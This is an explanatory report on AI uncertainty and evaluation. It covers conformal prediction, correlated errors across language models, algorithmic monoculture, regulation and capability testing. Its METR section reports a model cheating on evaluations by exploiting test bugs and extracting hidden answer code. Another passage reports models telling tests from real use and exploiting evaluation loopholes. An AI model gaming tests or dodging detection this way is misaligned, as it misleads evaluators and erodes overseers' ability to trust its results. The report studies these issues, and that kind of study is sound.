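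2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.85.
3. For a new slide, return every label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives three tumour types probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains the first two. A larger set signals more doubt, and a poor classifier returns large sets.

The guarantee holds because, if the new slide comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. For n labelled cases and an accepted failure rate α, the cut-off is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

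The formal assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable, and distribution shift violates it. If the classifier gives the right label a probability below 0.15 on 30% of another hospital's slides, the sets contain the right label only 70% of the time, and the procedure cannot detect this without new labels. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, so the sets could miss a rare tumour type every time.

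### Confident falsehoods

Spurious correlations can defeat all the usual signals that a language model is likely to be wrong. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people for *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace; otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on some of the profiles, then tested whether detectors could distinguish answers about those people from answers about people the models had never seen.

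The detectors used token probabilities, attention patterns or the network's internal states. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it reached 0.9. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

Researchers tested GPT-5 and three other models on SimpleQA and estimated how strongly each question was associated with an answer by counting how often their names and terms appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the association was stronger, the models tended to state higher confidence and their ten answers tended to agree more. In two open models, most detectors of wrong answers were barely better than chance where the associations were strongest. Asked which society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model named the Association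 for Computing Machinery, which is closely associated with computer scientists, instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar split between two kinds of falsehood. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together, or it may invent a birthplace for someone it has no information about. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, detectors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on invented answers but 0.48 to 0.69 on answers driven by associations. After being trained to refuse, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to invented answers and 33% of those that had led to answers driven by associations.

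Detectors are still useful, because most errors in this test occurred without a strong association. Even for the most popular subjects, 34% of answers were errors of this kind, while 14% were false because of a strong association. But those 14% look like correct recall, because the model produces both in much the same way.

A system's confidence reflects how strongly its training data support an answer, and misleading data can strongly support a false one. Suppose 90% of the people in the training data with a certain surname were born in Moscow. A model that gives Moscow a probability of 90% for a stranger with that surname is calibrated if the same pattern holds for the people users ask about. If only 20% of those people were born there, the model still gives Moscow 90%. Repeating the question or examining the model's internal states cannot reveal the error, because the model has no evidence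 that these people differ from those in its training data. Detecting the error takes outside information, such as a birth record.

Wang and colleagues also prove a related result for a simplified type of model. If such a model generalises well, it must make confident predictions for unseen cases wherever the training data contain a strong correlation, so no fixed confidence threshold can separate memorised cases from unseen ones. In their set-up, however, the correlation also holds for 99% of the unseen cases, so nearly all of these confident predictions are right. The theorem therefore shows that confidence cannot distinguish memorised answers from guesses based on the correlation, which are wrong only when the correlation fails.

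### Answering only some cases

In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Suppose a calibrated system handles 100 cases, 40 with 95% confidence, 30 with 80%, 20 with 60% and 10 with 50%.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
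|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 8 | 11.4% |
| 60% | 90% | 16 | 17.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 21 | 21.0% |

A system that gave all 100 cases 79% confidence would be just as accurate and also calibrated, but its selective risk would be about 21% at any coverage. How much an operator gains by refusing cases therefore depends on separation.

Calibration helps the operator choose the threshold. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. In the table, this means answering 40 cases and referring 60. The 2 errors count as 20 referrals, which brings the total to 80. The total would be 110 if the system answered 70 cases and 100 if it referred everything. An overconfident system would answer too many cases at the same threshold.

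Ding measured this trade-off using agreement among 50 answers to each science question. Students had collected the answers from older OpenAI models. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong for 52% of questions. Keeping only questions with at least 80% agreement left 77% of them, and the error rate was still 48%. The same rule helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, cutting the error rate from 42% to 28%, but it kept only 59% of the questions.

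A system can look up more information when it is unsure, instead of passing the case to a person. Xie and colleagues had a model retrieve documents only when its confidence was low. On trivia questions, this achieved 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches. The method does not correct confident errors, however, because the model answers those questions without searching.

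## Do different systems fail on the same cases?

A hospital that doubts its image reader can buy a second one, and a company can have one chatbot check another's answers. How much this helps depends on how often both systems are wrong about the same case. Suppose each errs on a share p of cases, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. Then

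share of cases on which both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two systems each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of cases, and the second system is right on 90% of the cases that the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err on 5.5% of cases, and the second is right on only 45% of the cases that the first gets wrong.

### Sources of shared error

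Systems that learn from the same data share its gaps. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the case where a group is missing from a shared training sample. Suppose the group makes up 1% of job applicants, and several firms train their models on the same 300 past applications. The probability that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Then every model may reject the group's qualified members, because the data contain no evidence about them. Retraining from different random starting weights doesn't help, because it reduces only errors caused by random choices during training. If two firms had independent samples of the same size, the probability that both lacked the group would be about 0.24%.

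Many products adapt the same foundation model and can inherit its faults. A model trained on another model's output may also learn that model's mistakes. Attackers can cause shared failures on purpose, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. Some cases are hard in themselves, so a blurred X-ray may mislead two systems that have nothing in common.

### How often language models make the same mistake

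Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

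They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models.

On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their joint errors. The researchers' fitted formula for HELM predicts 60% agreement on joint errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. An undisclosed common base would explain the match, but outsiders can't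 check whether there is one.

Forecasts seem to show the same pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so each pair of errors contains the same outcome. This creates a correlation even between unrelated forecasts:

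correlation = variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

If half the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. Unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have an error correlation of 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8, so a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence of a common fault. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

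### Hard questions or shared faults?

Models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two models always get 80% of questions right, and on each of the other 20%, each model has an independent 50% chance of being right. Each errs on 10% of all questions, and both err on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.44, even though they are independent on any given question.

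Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Tempting wrong answers can still inflate the agreement they measure. If each model, when wrong, picks one tempting option 80% of the time and each of two others 10% of the time, two independent models will agree on 66% of their joint errors (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random.

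Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that "too much agreement" has no meaning until someone specifies how much agreement to expect from independent models. They re-analysed both leaderboards with a standard model from psychological testing:

probability of a correct response = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the ability of the language model, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each answer option counted as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option was a difficult one. Once difficulty was included, the remaining correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

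This doesn't settle the question, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, since a question that all of them miss looks hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they could not decide between the two explanations. On Hugging Face, models clustered by developer and model family rather than by subject, so they conclude that some real monoculture exists there.

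When two models both fail on 5% of questions, the cause determines whether adding more models would help. In the coin-toss example, three models would all fail on 2.5% of questions, and five would all fail on 0.6%. If the 5% instead comes from a fault that every available model shares, the rate stays at 5% however many models an operator adds.

### Predicting which models fail together

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the way models write predicts which pairs share errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. With C for compressed length, the distance between two texts is

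distance = (C(both together) − smaller separate C) / larger separate C

If two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 together, the distance is 500/1,200, or 0.42. Texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou also compressed versions with the bytes shuffled, to separate the effect of character order from that of character frequency.

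They then counted shared wrong answers on ten other tests. To allow for tempting wrong options, they used the remaining 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose the same wrong answer to each question. This partly answers Jo and colleagues' objection. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten tests, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, so most of the variation remains unexplained. Shared error, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce joint failures, but it does not make the models independent.

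### Do models share internal representations?

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input at some layer. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations could explain shared errors.

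Researchers can measure convergence by comparing neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned photographs, they find the ten nearest photographs in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then count how many of those captions belong to those photographs. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), instead compare the similarities between all the items at once.

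Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate these scores. Longer lists of numbers raise the chance level of global measures. Deeper networks also give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer ones have 2,304, so the highest score rises even if nothing really matches. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which photograph, repeated the whole search, and used the results to set a threshold c that chance rarely exceeds:

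calibrated score = (score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if the score is below c

Calibration changes a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 to 0.125. After calibration, most of the growth in global similarity with model size disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this compares neighbours at the local level with distances at the global level. They linked all the items by the shortest possible network of connections, a minimum spanning tree, and found that models share more of these connections too as they get larger. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 88% of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

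In the same October 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues argue that Gröger and colleagues' calibration may have removed the global trend. The threshold comes from whichever pair of layers scores highest after shuffling, which may not be the pair that matches best on the real data. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 with model size into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

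The best-supported finding is therefore that different models place the same items near each other, but this is only loosely connected to whether they make the same errors. Two models may both place huskies near wolves and still draw the boundary between them differently. Agreement also does not show that the models have found the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar internal patterns do not establish what the patterns represent. Models trained on large datasets may simply develop similar useful structures.

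### When every firm uses the same algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

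Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks them correctly 40% of the time and at random otherwise, while the algorithm ranks them correctly 43% of the time. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. A firm can then expect to hire a candidate of the following value:

| The firm uses | Competitor uses a recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
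|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 1.220 | 1.212 |
| The algorithm | 1.244 | 1.215 |

Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But when both choose it, each gets 1.215, less than the 1.220 each would get if both used their own recruiters. If the shared list wrongly ranks the worst candidate second, the second firm to hire takes that candidate. An independent recruiter might have noticed the mistake.

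The loss here is tiny and disappears if the algorithm is right more than 44% of the time. The theorem proves that such a harmful range exists, but not that real algorithms fall into it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which analyses a related hiring market, likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

A more common objection is that a shared algorithm could shut the same people out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% under random, unrelated rankings. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share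 an algorithm. If every firm ranks applicants the same way, the runner-up at one firm is the first choice at the next. They take the loss of independent information more seriously, but suggest that firms could combine several algorithms into one shared system, if that proves practical.

Their reply applies to jobs but not to every decision. The number of cancer diagnoses is not fixed in advance, so a patient whose cancer one image reader misses gains nothing from a second reader that misses the same cases.

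### Checking and voting

Correlated errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Suppose a judge misses 20 of 100 questions, and a weaker model misses those and 20 more. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 questions, a judge that grades against its own answers will give the weaker model 72% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally inflated scores this way, often most for models from their own company. Judges also marked down models more accurate than themselves.

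For a panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, a common formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.42, the number of effective votes is 2.1. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above 1/0.42, or 2.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes for nine models from seven families, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

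Using the best models from several companies may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on a test of choosing the better of two answers. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. This difference was less consistent on a second test, and the experiment did not identify what caused it.

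A less accurate checker can catch more errors if its mistakes overlap less with the main model's. Suppose the main model errs on 10% of cases. A checker that also errs on 10%, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the main model's, leaves 4.8% of cases wrong and undetected. A checker that errs on 20%, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves 2.8%. But the less accurate checker also wrongly disputes the main model on 17% of all cases, compared with 5% for the more accurate one. Which checker is better depends on the cost of reviewing those disputes.

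Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one collection and 6 of 200 in another, far more than expected from the pairwise correlations. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those questions. These counts are small, but they are a reason to measure joint failures directly on labelled cases from the intended use.

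Changing the task can reduce shared errors without a new model. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes having models state precisely, in two formal languages, what a program should do. Among pairs of wrong statements, the share with the same error fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. A calculator, test program or birth record that can settle the question is usually a better check than another model, because its errors do not come from the same training data.

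## What does the shared basis mean for assessing capability and risk?

Regulators, developers and buyers have to decide whether systems built in much the same way should face the same rules and tests. Some argue that a shared basis justifies shared rules. Others think that "AI" covers things too different to judge together, or that safeguards should depend on what a system can measurably do. A face recogniser, a chatbot and an image generator are a good test of these positions because they share a method but can cause very different harms.

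### The case for shared rules

The term "foundation model" comes from a Stanford report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They warned that developers were building more and more products on a few base models, and that every product adapted from a model inherits its defects. They also pointed out that many abilities of these models emerge from training without anyone designing them, so nobody can list the defects in advance. If 1,000 products share a faulty base model, its developer can look for the fault once, whereas each product maker would have to find it separately and most could not repair it. This is a good argument for placing duties on the developers of base models.

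The European Union's AI Act uses one broad definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. This definition covers all three examples. The reasons for a common definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12* include legal certainty, agreement with international bodies and room for new technology. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that nobody should apply the definition mechanically.

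The Act's duties for general-purpose models cover less. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the test is whether training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the computation for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters passes the threshold after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, models above the threshold are still exempt if they are specialised, for instance in transcription or weather forecasting. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, must also notify the Commission and work to reduce those risks. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited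 GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The argument from inherited defects is strong for products that share a base model but much weaker for those that share only a training method. A face recogniser trained from scratch on photographs of faces, for example, inherits nothing from a chatbot.

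### The case for separate treatment

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to people, from generative AI. They argue that much predictive AI does not work and perhaps never will, because people's futures depend on events that no dataset contains. Generative AI, in their view, is immature but often useful. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), calling "AI" a marketing term and preferring to ask what a particular product automates.

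Bommasani and colleagues concede that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a model that people could adapt to countless uses. A wrongful arrest and a fake intimate photograph have different victims and need different remedies, even if gradient descent trained the systems behind both.

However, it is hard to divide models into distinct kinds. A face recogniser does not generate anything, and it does not forecast either, because whether two photographs show the same person is already settled. A chatbot becomes a predictive system when an employer has it rate job applicants. With light tuning, Google's image generator became a segmentation model, Vision Banana. The objection therefore supports assessing each use separately more than it supports sorting models into kinds.

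### Thresholds for measured capability

Many developers of leading models tie their safeguards to test results. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts. The frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which the developer adds a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm counts as "High" and requires safeguards. A model that could open unprecedented routes counts as "Critical", and OpenAI commits to halting development until its safeguards meet a higher standard.

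This approach does not depend on how developers built a model or what they call it, and it allows a response to a dangerous ability before anyone has misused that ability. But most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images get less emphasis. Those are among the main risks of face recognisers and image generators.

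| | Face recogniser | Chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system under the EU definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model under the EU test | No | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
| Typical serious harm | Wrongful arrest, tracking | Dangerous advice, help with attacks | Fake evidence, intimate images |
| Main focus of developers' frameworks | No | Yes | No |

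Capability is also different from risk. A more accurate face recogniser makes fewer false matches but makes it easier to track people, so the same improvement can lower one risk and raise another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes ability from propensity. Evidence that a system can complete a task does not establish when it will attempt the task, or whether its permissions would let it cause harm.

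It seems reasonable to combine the approaches, with duties for base models because systems built on them inherit their defects, rules for particular uses because of their consequences, and thresholds for abilities dangerous enough to need safeguards before release. All three depend on knowing what a system does, and much of the method for finding out is the same for every system.

### What carries over between systems

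Assessors can use largely the same list of possible failures for different systems. The survey by Yang, Han and colleagues covers nine topics, including bias, security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty and distribution shift, across language, multimodal, image and video models. Each failure takes different forms in different systems. Under distribution shift, for example, a face recogniser may fail with a new camera, a chatbot with an unfamiliar dialect and an image generator with an unusual art style. The survey deals with systems used as their developers intend, so an assessor has to add deliberate misuse to the list.

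The statistics of sampling carry over as well, but the consequences of a failure do not. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a rough estimate, an assessor can start with

uncorrected failures = uses × failure rate × share that nobody corrects in time

Suppose three systems each fail in 1% of a million uses. The shares in this table are invented:

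| Failure | Share not corrected in time | Uncorrected failures | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator draws four apples instead of five | 1% | 100 | A flawed poster |
| Face recogniser suggests the wrong suspect | 20% | 2,000 | A wrongful arrest |
| Chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine | 50% | 5,000 | An injury |

The person who asked for five apples can count them, but the person who asked about the dose may not be able to notice the error. Autonomy can further raise the share of errors that go uncorrected. A user can correct an email that a chatbot only drafts, but if the chatbot can also send it, a mistake may reach the recipient before anyone has checked the email. An assessor therefore can't assume that a failure rate tolerable in one product is tolerable in another, even if both use the same model.

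### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This is 5% when p is 0.99%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. A convenient approximation is

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests, if none failed

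Testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation works only if the tests are a random sample of real uses. Suppose the tests are all in English, but 10% of real questions are in other languages. From the 300 passes, we can infer that the failure rate is at most about 1% on the English questions, but we can't infer a limit for the others. If the system fails on all the others, the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9%.

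Random sampling is also the wrong model for an attack. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards, a test of 300 random prompts will probably miss it. But an attacker who finds that prompt can use it as often as they like and share it.

### The gap between tests and use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between a system's results in tests before release and its usefulness or risk in practice. According to the summary in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the causes include tests that are too narrow, test material in the training data, and differences between testing and use. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could then go undetected, because even prompts that perfectly represented real use would not produce the behaviour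 seen in real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make tests more realistic. Developers take earlier conversations with identifying details removed, have the new model write the next reply in each, and check the replies for misbehaviour. They use the results to forecast how often users will encounter misbehaviour, and can check the forecast after release. Agents that use tools are the hardest to test this way, because testers may have to reconstruct files, websites or other outside systems as they were at the time. Old conversations may also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

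### Three time horizons for one model

Even when a test is fixed, the result can depend on how testers score it. The non-profit research group METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates in June:

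| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software.

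The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers drop those four tasks. These tasks would be beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

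Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours therefore extrapolates far beyond the longest task. Discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around 71 hours.

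METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of capability. The highest does not show that the model can do 270 hours of software work, because finding a leaked answer is a different skill from writing the program. The lowest may be too low, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, but someone studying whether a model can break out of restrictions should treat the same attempts as evidence that it sometimes can.

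METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading systems, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

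METR was somewhat reassured about OpenAI's ability to detect worse behaviour because the cheating was easy to see. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Fewer detected cases of bad behaviour can therefore mean either that a model is safer or that the monitoring has stopped working.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

METR's tasks measure what a model can do by itself, but some risks depend on what people can do with its help. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which has raised concern that they could help novices make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading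 language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

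The main outcome, in the first row, shows no significant difference. The last row is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people with language models had finished, that group would have been ahead.

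Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest drop in the success rate, no effect, and more than a doubling. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

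The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, despite their benchmark scores. Filters outside the models can't explain this, because the researchers had the developers' safety classifiers switched off. A more likely reason is that novices struggled to ask the right questions or recognise wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

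The trial does not rule out that language models help, and it does not show how much they would help a trained biologist. It tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what a test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

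One common problem is convenience sampling, in which researchers use whatever questions are available. Mathematics exams that forbid calculators, for instance, use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. Another problem is that a test can measure several abilities at once. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 90% of questions but follows the required answer format only 70% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 63%, and a reader may mistake a formatting problem for poor reasoning.

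The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. Some of its categories also depend on judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in the training data. Bean and colleagues point out that reusing old material makes this more likely, and 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused earlier benchmarks or human exams. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can solve 60% of the others. It scores

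0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

A model that would score 60% on new questions can score higher on equally difficult published ones if it has memorised some of the answers. Popular tests are particularly vulnerable to this, because many websites copy them and language models memorise repeated text. To check for memorisation, testers can compare scores on old questions with scores on equally difficult ones that they wrote after the model was trained. Keeping a test private also helps, but it doesn't stop developers from training on similar questions.

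### Abilities that ordinary tests miss

Contamination makes a system look more capable than it is. Poor elicitation has the opposite effect, because testers haven't found the prompts, tools or extra training that bring out what the system can do. Gabeur and colleagues believe that the light tuning used to make Vision Banana brought out abilities the original image generator already had.

How far an assessor should go depends on who will have access to the model. If users can only type prompts, the assessor should try many prompts and combinations of tools. If anyone can download the parameters, the assessment should include fine-tuning, because an attacker could do the same. METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it calls "railfree", and the biology trial ran without safety classifiers. Tests without safeguards help separate what a model can do from what the finished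 product allows. The product should also be tested, to find out whether its safeguards work well or are easy to avoid.

Failing to elicit an ability from a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger if skilled testers had as much time, data and access as the likely users or attackers, and if the same methods brought out similar abilities in other models.

### Assessing one image generator

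Suppose a company publishes street photographs and wants an image generator to mark every person so that ordinary software can blur them. An assessor begins with the intended purpose and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the EU Act defines. The intended purpose is to hide people's identities. A foreseeable misuse is using the same model to search the photographs for a particular person. The two uses differ in law as well as in their effects, because the Act's definition of biometric identification involves comparing a person's biometric data with a database, and marking everyone for blurring does not require that.

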